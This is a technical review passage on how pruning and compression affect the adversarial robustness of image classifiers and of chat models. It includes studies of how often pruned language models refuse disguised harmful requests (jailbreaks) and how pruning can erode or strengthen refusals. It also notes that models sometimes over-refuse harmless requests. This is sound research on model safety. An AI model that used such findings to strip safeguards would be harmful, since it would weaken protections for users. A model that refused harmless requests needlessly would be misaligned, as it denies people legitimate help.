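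Results from low-rank compression may not carry over to pruning. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) compared how sparsity and rank affect the recurrent weights of a control network. The singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, decayed more slowly as sparsity rose but more quickly as rank fell. Sparsity therefore made these matrices stretch different directions more evenly, which is the opposite of what the conditioning explanation requires. However, these matrices were orthogonally initialised and untrained, while Wei and colleagues found the jump in condition number after pruning VGG-16.

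## Removing whole neurons or filters: weight concentrated in a few directions

When a few neurons or filters carry most of a network's weight, one can remove the rest with little loss of accuracy. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) argue that this concentration also makes the network easier to attack. Like the Lipschitz explanation, their account depends on the size of the weights, but it also depends on how evenly a layer spreads them. It suggests one way robustness could first rise and then fall as a network becomes sparser.

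### The same total weight in fewer rows

Each row of a weight matrix holds the weights into one neuron. A layer has high neuron compressibility if a few rows account for most of its total absolute weight, and high spectral compressibility if a few singular values account for most of their sum. To measure either one, Barsbey and colleagues keep the k largest values and compute ε, the share of the total in the remaining values. They also compute the spread β, which is 1 minus the ratio of the smallest kept value to the largest. For the lists (10, 2, 1, 1) and (6, 6, 1, 1) with k = 2, ε is 0.14 in both cases, but β is 0.8 for the first and 0 for the second.

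Concentration matters because it can raise a layer's operator norm without increasing its total weight, measured here by the Frobenius norm. The three 4 by 4 matrices below have the same Frobenius norm.

| Matrix | Frobenius norm | l∞ operator norm | l2 operator norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 in every entry | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One row of ones, zeros elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 2 |

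Suppose an attacker raises all four inputs by 0.1. If every entry of the weight matrix is 0.5, each output rises by 0.2. If the matrix instead has one row of ones and zeros elsewhere, one output rises by 0.4 and the others don't change. The two matrices have the same l2 norm, and each has only one nonzero singular value, so their spectral concentration is equally extreme.

A larger operator norm in one layer doesn't always make the whole network more sensitive. If the next layer adds the four outputs together, the attacker changes the sum by 0.8 with the evenly filled matrix but by only 0.4 with the single row. Concentrating the weights reduces robustness when later layers pass on the amplified change and the image's own signal doesn't grow in proportion.

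### Structure times scale

Halving every weight leaves the compressibility of a layer unchanged but halves its operator norm. Barsbey and colleagues therefore separate the two effects. For a layer with h inputs and h outputs, their spectral bound is:

‖W‖₂ ≤ [ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · √h/k ] · ‖W‖_F

The expression in brackets describes the structure, and the Frobenius norm gives the scale. The bound grows when fewer singular values dominate (a smaller k) or the dominant ones are more unequal (a larger β). A similar bound for the l∞ norm uses rows instead of singular values.

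This upper bound is too loose to show much about highly concentrated layers. The l2 operator norm cannot exceed the Frobenius norm, so in a layer 400 neurons wide, with ε and β at zero, the formula gives no tighter limit once k is 20 or less. A lower bound in the appendix supports the argument better. If only k singular values are nonzero, the operator norm is at least ‖W‖_F/√k. In the same layer, that minimum is a twentieth of the Frobenius norm when all 400 directions are in use, a tenth with 100 and a fifth with 25. At a fixed Frobenius norm, strong enough spectral concentration therefore must raise the layer's operator norm.

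To bound a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layer bounds and correct for how closely the strong directions of neighbouring layers align. If one layer amplifies a change in a direction that has no effect on the next layer, the attack fails. The correction makes their bound tighter than a plain product of norms.

They compared the bound with the robustness gap, which here means the average loss under attack minus the average loss on clean images. The test used small networks with two hidden layers of 300 neurons, trained to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. Across networks of different rank, the correlation between the bound and the measured gap was 0.947, although the bound was about ten times too large. The bound can therefore rank these networks, but the test doesn't establish that concentration caused the differences, because lowering the rank also reduces the number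 of parameters.

### Networks trained to be compressible

Barsbey and colleagues tested this more directly on a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons, trained on MNIST with a penalty on the sum of the singular values. They reset the layer's Frobenius norm to a fixed value at every step, so the penalty could change the structure of the weights but not their scale. As they strengthened the penalty, the network tolerated losing more singular directions, but its robust accuracy fell sharply.

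They also checked whether attacks used the directions that the theory identifies. In a similar pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10, attacks on the ordinary network spread over all 20 strongest directions, while attacks on the compressible network concentrated on a few. The attacks also changed the compressible network's hidden outputs more, relative to their size for the clean image. This is stronger evidence than a larger norm alone, because scaling up the weights would leave that ratio unchanged.

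In larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, both robust accuracy and its ratio to clean accuracy also fell as compressibility increased. Barsbey and colleagues tested a fully connected network with four hidden layers and a ResNet18. They increased neuron compressibility with group lasso, which penalizes the sum of the rows' Euclidean lengths, and spectral compressibility by limiting each layer's rank. For the ResNet18, they used a version of group lasso that doesn't reward smaller weights.

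The appendix gives exact figures for two transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a pretrained Swin Transformer on SVHN. They attacked both with AutoAttack's version of PGD, apparently at an l∞ budget of 2/255.

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, robust | Swin, clean | Swin, robust |
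|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin Transformer lost 30 points of robust accuracy but only 1.4 points of clean accuracy. Neither network was pruned, so having fewer weights can't explain the loss. Reduced capacity still might, because rows close to zero contribute little even when present.

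Barsbey and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. They fine-tuned it on captioned photographs with the sparsity penalty and tested it on ImageNet without training it for that task. Even this limited retraining made it less robust. The weakness also carried over to a new task when they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, froze it and added a new final layer for CIFAR-10.

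Adversarial training, with attacked images making up half of each batch and a budget of 8/255, raised robust accuracy overall. But robust accuracy still fell by a similar proportion as compressibility increased.

### Universal perturbations

If a layer amplifies the same few directions for every input, one perturbation should be able to fool the network on many images. Larger weights that aren't concentrated in this way should make the network more sensitive but shouldn't favour any single direction. Barsbey and colleagues tested this difference in the fully connected network. In one series they raised the Frobenius norm without a sparsity penalty, and in the other they kept the norm fixed and increased neuron compressibility.

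Both changes lowered accuracy under ordinary attacks, which tailor a perturbation to each image, but only higher compressibility also made the network vulnerable to universal perturbations. The same was true of a ResNet18. Training ResNet18 networks on universal perturbations reduced the spread among the strongest filters far more than ordinary adversarial training did. These results distinguish the effects of concentration and scale more clearly than a fall in robust accuracy alone could.

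### A compressible network and a pruned one

Most of these networks were easy to prune but had not been pruned, and pruning can change a network's behavior considerably. Barsbey and colleagues adversarially trained two ResNet18 networks, one with the sparsity penalty and one without, then removed a growing share of the filters from both. Before pruning, the network trained with the penalty was less robust. As more filters were removed, the ordinary network lost its clean and robust accuracy, while the network trained with the penalty kept much more of both. None of the pruned networks was more accurate than the unpruned ordinary network on either clean or attacked images.

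Which network is more robust therefore depends on the pruning ratio. There is no reason to use the penalty if every filter will be kept, but the compressible network is more robust at high pruning ratios.

Removing whole rows can't raise a layer's operator norm. The largest row sum stays the same if the row with that sum is kept, and the l2 norm of part of a matrix never exceeds that of the whole. Removing single weights can raise the l2 norm, as the earlier two-by-two example of cancelling weights showed. Under this explanation, the damage happens when training concentrates the weight, and it remains after pruning. Pruning neurons can still make the whole network more sensitive if their effects used to cancel those of the remaining neurons in a later layer.

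Retraining can make the weights concentrated again. Barsbey and colleagues pruned filters from an adversarially trained ResNet18 and then fine-tuned it. With both natural and adversarial fine-tuning, robust accuracy declined much faster than clean accuracy as they pruned more. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, found that adversarial retraining restored most of the robustness of filter-pruned networks. The findings are compatible if retraining restores both kinds of accuracy, but clean accuracy more completely.

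Two changes based on the theory helped pruned networks keep more of their clean and robust accuracy. During training, Barsbey and colleagues limited the variation among the largest 5% of filters in each layer. When pruning, they removed filters until every layer had lost the same share of its total weight, rather than the same share of its filters. The improvement supports the theory, although avoiding bottlenecks in small layers could also explain part of it.

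### Shrinking first, concentrating later

Ordinary group lasso has two opposing effects on robustness. It makes the weights smaller overall, which lowers the operator norm, and it concentrates them in fewer rows, which raises the norm. Barsbey and colleagues deliberately removed the first effect in their main experiments. When they restored it in an appendix experiment with a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose slightly at very low penalty strengths, then fell as the effect of concentration outweighed that of smaller weights.

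For example, suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 rows, and all the weights in the rows still in use are equal. Its l∞ operator norm is then √(100/r) times its Frobenius norm, where r is the number of rows in use.

| Penalty | Rows in use | Frobenius norm | l∞ operator norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Light | 64 | 7 | 8.75 |
| Stronger | 25 | 6 | 12 |
| Heavy | 4 | 5 | 25 |

The total weight falls at every step, but the operator norm falls at first and then rises because the surviving rows grow. If the 25 rows in the third line had kept their original weights, the Frobenius norm would be 5 and the operator norm would still be 10.

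This mechanism could plausibly explain why robustness rises and then falls, without involving overfitting or the removal of fragile features. But the evidence for the rise is limited. The initial gain was small, and the experiment varied the strength of a penalty, not the share of weights removed. ResNet18 and WideResNet-101-2, though not VGG16, also showed a slight initial rise with the version of group lasso that doesn't reward smaller weights, so shrinking weights can't be the only source of early gains.

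Robustness can also rise and fall this way without a sparsity penalty. When Barsbey and colleagues increased the learning rate, robustness to l∞ attacks improved at first, but the improvement disappeared once the higher rate began to concentrate weight in fewer rows.

### Single weights work differently

The argument doesn't carry over directly to unstructured pruning, because concentrating weight in a few entries within a row lowers the l∞ operator norm, whereas concentrating it in a few rows raises it. For example, a row of four ones and a row with a single weight of 2 both have a Euclidean length of 2, but their absolute values sum to 4 and 2 respectively. An attacker who can shift every input by 0.1 can therefore move the output by 0.4 with the first row but only 0.2 with the second.

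Barsbey and colleagues tested this by adding an L1 penalty, which pushes individual weights towards zero. The penalty could make up for the harm that concentrating weight in a few rows did against l∞ attacks, but it didn't help against l2 attacks on networks with high spectral compressibility. The penalty also shrinks weights overall, but any benefit from that alone should have appeared in both tests. These results fit the linear theorem of Guo and colleagues, in which sparsity can help against l∞ attacks but not l2 attacks.

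Structured and unstructured sparsity can thus have opposite effects at the same percentage of zeros. A 75% sparse layer might keep a quarter of its rows in full or a quarter of the weights in every row. If both layers have the same Frobenius norm, the theory predicts a higher l∞ norm for the one that keeps full rows.

### Low-rank training

Low-rank training is an extreme case of spectral compressibility, because it allows only a limited number of nonzero singular values. The table shows Savostianova and colleagues' results for naturally trained LeNet5 networks on MNIST, under FGSM at a budget of 0.06. The last two rows use their limit on the condition number, set at 1.1.

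| Network | Parameters removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 99.08% | 93.28% |
| Simple low-rank | 50% | 98.70% | 90.94% |
| Simple low-rank | 80% | 98.39% | 86.87% |
| Low-rank with limit | 50% | 98.73% | 96.68% |
| Low-rank with limit | 80% | 98.77% | 94.77% |

Without the limit, accuracy under attack fell by 6.4 points at 80% compression, although clean accuracy barely changed. With the limit, the compressed networks were more robust than the ordinary network. They still used few directions, so low rank alone doesn't make a network fragile. In Barsbey and colleagues' terms, the limit removes nearly all the spread β but leaves k small. The total scale of the weights may also have differed, and FGSM is a weak attack, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the smaller spread.

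Schotthöfer and colleagues also report that, with their penalty on unequal singular values, a network compressed by more than 94% was at least as accurate under attack as the uncompressed network.

### Filters and single weights in practice

Some experiments seem to contradict the idea that structured sparsity is riskier. *Structured Bayesian Compression for Deep Neural Networks Based on The Turbo-VBI Approach* (2023) compared two structured and two unstructured methods on LeNet and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing images. The structured methods produced networks that were more robust to FGSM. The paper suggests that gathering the weights into groups helps a network resist noise, which is nearly the opposite of what Barsbey and colleagues argue. One of the unstructured methods pruned before training and may have removed important weights, so the difference may reflect how well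 each method chose which weights to remove.

Jordao and Pedrini found that removing layers from ResNet56 raised its accuracy under FGSM by 3.20 points, almost as much as removing filters, but removing both raised it by only 0.36 points. They think the combined cut was too severe. Light structured pruning may therefore help in some cases, though none of these tests used an iterative attack. The transfer tests in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* are consistent with the idea that a pruned network inherits the original network's weaknesses, but they don't show how well it would resist attacks designed for it.

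With adversarial training, structured pruning is usually harder. In *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2024) adapted their method, HARP, to remove whole channels. This version first scores each input channel by the sum of its absolute weights, and it targets a set amount of computation per image instead of a set number of weights. HARP and the ADMM method of Ye and colleagues performed similarly up to a fourfold reduction in computation, but the ADMM networks lost more accuracy than the HARP networks at tenfold and twentyfold reductions. HYDRA did considerable damage after only a twofold reduction.

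HYDRA does much better when it removes individual weights. The next table shows Zhao and Wressnegger's results for unstructured pruning of a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The dense network had 45.30% robust accuracy.

| Method | 99% sparsity | 99.9% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 37.64% | 18.80% |
| HYDRA | 40.89% | 23.97% |
| HARP | 45.58% | 34.32% |

HARP matched the dense network when it kept one weight in a hundred, but lost a quarter of its robust accuracy when it kept one in a thousand. Reduction in computation and sparsity are different measures, so the channel and weight results aren't exactly comparable. Still, HYDRA's early failure with channels suggests that a method that selects single weights well may not select larger structures well.

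Published results for structured methods also need checking. Madaan and colleagues reported 56.21% robust accuracy for a VGG16 pruned by removing fragile features. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the published code rescaled the images beyond the range 0 to 1 but clipped the adversarial perturbations to that range, which weakened the attack. They reproduced the reported accuracy with this error in place, so the figure is probably too high.

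Much of HARP's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from how it distributes the cuts across layers. When Zhao and Wressnegger gave HYDRA the layer sparsities chosen by LAMP, its robust accuracy under PGD at 99% sparsity rose from 45.84% to 50.07%, close to HARP's 50.36%. A poor distribution can reduce accuracy to chance. At 99.9% sparsity, another method left only two of the 1,728 weights in VGG16's first layer, and accuracy fell to 10%. But no single rule works everywhere. On ImageNet, the LAMP sparsities lowered HYDRA's robust accuracy at 99% sparsity from 12.35% to 9.71%, while HARP, which learned its own, reached 14.67%.

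## Pruned language models and resistance to harmful requests

Developers train many chat models to refuse harmful requests, and users sometimes try to get around this by disguising the request, an attack called a jailbreak. A robust model still refuses. *Pruning for Protection* (Hasan, Rugina and Wang, 2024) found that light pruning made one model refuse disguised requests more often, while slightly heavier pruning made it refuse them less often than before it was pruned. Image classifiers show a similar pattern, in which robustness rises and then falls as sparsity increases, but the fall begins at a much higher sparsity. Later studies of newer chat models report both large losses and large gains in robustness, depending on what the pruning method removes.

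### Scoring weights by size and input

Hasan and colleagues used Wanda, a pruning method for large language models. It gives each weight the score

S = |W| · ‖X‖₂

where W is the weight and ‖X‖₂ is the l2 norm of the values that reach it while the model processes a sample of text. For each output of a layer, Wanda removes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has a norm of 1, while another is 0.1 and its input has a norm of 10. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight, but Wanda removes the first, because the scores are 0.5 and 1.

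Wanda damages a language model much less than magnitude pruning does. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced Wanda, measured perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. At 50% sparsity without retraining, the perplexity of LLaMA-7B rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda and to 17.29 with magnitude pruning.

### Refusal rates at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity

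Hasan and colleagues tested three models with seven billion weights each: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2. They pruned only the attention layers, which control how much the model uses each earlier word when it processes a new one, and did not retrain the models afterward. In LLaMA-2, the attention layers hold about a third of the weights, so 30% sparsity in those layers amounts to about 10% sparsity in the whole model.

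The test used 225 harmful requests written for the study, each disguised in ten ways. The table shows how often LLaMA-2 Chat refused, averaged over the ten disguises. The last row shows how often it refused the same requests undisguised.

| Type of request | Dense | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech and discrimination | 69.6% | 73.3% | 74.2% | 63.3% |
| Misinformation | 38.0% | 40.9% | 46.4% | 36.4% |
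| Security threats and cybercrime | 72.0% | 75.6% | 78.2% | 62.2% |
| Substance abuse and dangerous practices | 74.9% | 77.6% | 79.8% | 70.2% |
| Unlawful activities | 58.0% | 62.7% | 65.8% | 56.2% |
| All disguised requests | 62.5% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 57.7% |
| All undisguised requests | 85.8% | 85.3% | 89.3% | 86.7% |

The model refused disguised requests more often as sparsity increased to 20%, but with further pruning its refusals fell below the dense model's level in all five categories. The overall gain at 20% sparsity is 6.4 percentage points, although the paper's summary gives an average increase of 8.5%. At 30%, the model still refused undisguised requests about as often as the dense model did, so a test using only those requests would have missed the loss, just as clean accuracy can hide a loss of robustness in an image classifier.

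The effect of pruning varied widely between disguises. At 20% sparsity, one disguise accounts for about a third of the total gain, with refusals rising from 61.8% to 83.6%. With another, the pruned model refused slightly less often than the unpruned one. With only ten disguises tested, the average gain on similar disguises could plausibly be from about 1 to 12 percentage points.

The drop in refusals below the dense model's rate is less certain, because it came entirely from three of the ten disguises. At 30% sparsity, the average refusal rate fell from 44.6% to 21.2% for those three but rose from 70.2% to 73.3% for the other seven. The sparsity threshold therefore depends on the attack, as it depends on the perturbation budget in image classifiers.

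The scoring may also exaggerate the danger at 30%. Hasan and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it was wrong or irrelevant. They noticed that all versions of the model gave less informative answers to the most complex disguises, and two of those disguises were among the three with large drops in refusals. So some of the lost refusals may have become useless answers rather than harmful ones.

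A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 classified the answers. It agreed with human labels on all 59 validation examples, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of about 5%. Errors that affect every sparsity level equally would largely cancel out in the comparison.

Vicuna also refused more often after moderate pruning, while Mistral changed little. LLaMA-2 Chat had the most safety training and showed the largest increase in refusals, so pruning may strengthen refusals that a model has already learned. The evidence is weak because the three models also differ in other ways.

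### General ability and harmless requests

A model can refuse more often because it has become less able to understand or answer. Hasan and colleagues checked for this with standard tests of general ability. The table gives some results for LLaMA-2 Chat. MMLU contains questions on 57 subjects, GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems, and AltQA tests whether the model can find a number in a long document.

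| Test | Dense | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.32% | 48.10% | 47.49% | 47.04% |
| GSM8K | 19.71% | 17.82% | 18.20% | 15.47% |
| AltQA | 52.19% | 52.63% | 51.97% | 48.68% |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 6.943 | 7.019 | 7.158 | 7.259 |

At 20% sparsity, these scores changed by less than two points, so a general loss of understanding probably doesn't explain the extra refusals. At 30%, the model's score on arithmetic problems fell by about a fifth, which suggests that pruning had begun to affect more than refusals.

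However, these tests don't show whether the pruned model also refused harmless requests more often. MMLU, for example, is usually scored by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so it wouldn't record a refusal. Hasan and colleagues didn't test the model on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or on harmless requests in the same disguises, either of which would have been a better control.

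Refusal rates for unsafe and harmless requests can move together. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that a dense Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and one form of retraining, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones, so the difference between the two rates barely changed, from 46 points to 44. Much of the drop in refusals of unsafe requests may therefore reflect a lower tendency to refuse any request, and the gain in LLaMA-2 Chat could similarly reflect a higher tendency to refuse.

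### Pruning as regularisation

Hasan and colleagues think that Wanda acts as a regulariser, helping the model apply its safety training to unfamiliar prompts. They offer three kinds of evidence for this view, which resembles the overfitting explanation for image classifiers.

The pruned models concentrated their attention on fewer words and shifted it from the text disguising the harmful request to the request itself. This shift grew with sparsity, but refusals fell as sparsity rose from 20% to 30%. Sharper attention may help at first, but it can't explain this decline.

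The second piece of evidence is that disguising a harmful request raised its perplexity more in the pruned models, which Hasan and colleagues interpret as a penalty on artificial language. The larger increase shows that the pruned models processed the disguises differently, but not that this difference caused them to refuse.

Wanda improved the predictions of linear regression models when the test data differed from the training data. These models have no safety training and do not refuse requests, so this result shows only that pruning can have this regularising effect.

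A more direct test would compare Wanda with another regulariser, or with random pruning at the same sparsity. If pruning regularises the model, the pruned model should also distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately, not just refuse more often.

### Adversarial robustness at 50% sparsity

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) pruned much more heavily, removing two weights from every group of four. They pruned the 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA-2, LLaMA-2 Chat and Vicuna with magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT (which also adjusts the remaining weights), and did not retrain the models.

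*Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024) tested compressed language models on general knowledge and eight aspects of trustworthiness. Pruning lowered scores by more than five points on at least three of these measures. Results for most aspects differed between models, so the study doesn't establish a uniform effect on adversarial robustness. Storing the weights at 8-bit precision, which saves about as much memory as pruning, lowered scores by less than three points on every measure.

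The adversarial test, AdvGLUE++, measures how well a model classifies adversarially altered text, not how well it resists jailbreaks. Hong and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer, so a model that became more likely to refuse would score worse on their test but better on that of Hasan and colleagues. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, and their results can't be joined into one curve from 10% to 50% sparsity.

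The pruning pattern also affects how much pruning damages a model. In the original Wanda experiments, LLaMA-7B pruned to 50% sparsity had a perplexity of 7.26 when any half of the weights for each output could be removed, but 11.53 when two of every four had to be removed. Some of the damage that Hong and colleagues found may come from this restriction rather than from sparsity itself.

Having fewer weights doesn't seem to explain the loss of robustness. The dense LLaMA-2 Chat model with seven billion weights scored over five points higher on AdvGLUE++ than the dense 13-billion-weight version. Hong and colleagues trained neither model, and the two may differ in more than size, but the result shows that a smaller model can be more robust on this test.

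In *Towards Robust Pruning*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2023) noted that methods for pruning language models required retraining and struggled to improve adversarial robustness as sparsity increased.

### Newer models and other pruning methods

These early experiments used models from 2023, but more recent work has found that pruning can reduce refusals in newer models too. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* removed whole layers from small language models, a form of structured pruning. Refusals of unsafe requests fell in every model family. Refusal rates ranged from 66% to 97% before pruning and from 29% to 51% afterward. The classifier used to count refusals agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample of 240 responses. It slightly undercounted refusals, but by far too little to explain the decline.

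Protecting the components linked to safety training can limit such losses. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) tested LLaMA-2-7B, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemma-3-12B on disguised requests at a pruning ratio of 30%. Its method keeps those components when it detects an adversarial prompt. All three models refused more often with this method than with random pruning or an earlier method that lacked this protection. The comparison included only pruned models, so it doesn't show whether any of them became more robust than its dense version.

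*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports a much larger gain than Hasan and colleagues did. Pruning weights linked to unsafe answers raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%. The pruned and dense models predicted the text of unsafe prompts almost equally well, which the paper presents as evidence that pruning preserved the model's understanding. But a model can understand a prompt and still refuse it needlessly, so this result doesn't rule out an increase in refusals of harmless requests.

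These studies used different pruning methods than Hasan and colleagues did, so they neither confirm nor refute the gain from Wanda at 20% sparsity. They do show that removing weights doesn't generally produce such a gain. Which weights are removed can matter more than how many, as in image classifiers pruned with HYDRA.

### Why the threshold is so low

LLaMA-2 Chat began to refuse fewer harmful requests when somewhere between 20% and 30% of the weights in its attention layers were removed, or about 6% to 10% of all its weights. By contrast, many retrained image classifiers kept or improved their robustness with at least half of their weights removed.

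The Lipschitz explanation doesn't apply directly to disguised requests, because they aren't small input changes of measured size. The theorems on parameter counts also depend on distances between inputs, and they don't give the number of weights a model needs to refuse harmful requests. A model that keeps about 90% of its weights is unlikely to have too few overall.

Refusals may instead depend on a small part of the model. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei et al., 2024) found that removing about 3% of the parameters could compromise safety with little effect on general usefulness. At its most favourable setting, Wanda removed about twice that share from LLaMA-2 Chat, yet refusals increased, so it must have spared most of the weights that refusals depend on.

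Heavier pruning may remove the weights involved in refusing harmful requests. Wanda scores a weight by its inputs on a sample of text. If that text contains few harmful requests, weights that are active mainly during refusals will get low scores. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal behaviour in the middle of the network and in its MLP layers, which process each word separately. This could help explain why Hasan and colleagues got the largest safety gain when they pruned only the attention layers.

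The lack of retraining probably also lowers the threshold. Retraining let Han and colleagues prune AlexNet much further before it lost accuracy, and it might have restored LLaMA-2 Chat's refusals at 30% sparsity. Even without retraining, AlexNet tolerated far more pruning than LLaMA-2 Chat did, although accuracy on photographs and refusal of disguised requests are very different measures.

The retraining data also matter. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, retraining the pruned Qwen model with safety examples restored the dense model's high refusal rates with as few as one million tokens (words or parts of words). The method that left it refusing only 50% of unsafe requests used no safety examples. Image classifiers similarly need attacked images during retraining to keep their robustness, but the safety examples also brought back Qwen's refusals of harmless requests.

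Training can also make refusals less dependent on a few components. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, gradually removed neurons important for safety while training the rest of the model to take over their role. Across four models, this made refusals substantially harder to undo by later pruning and left general abilities largely intact.
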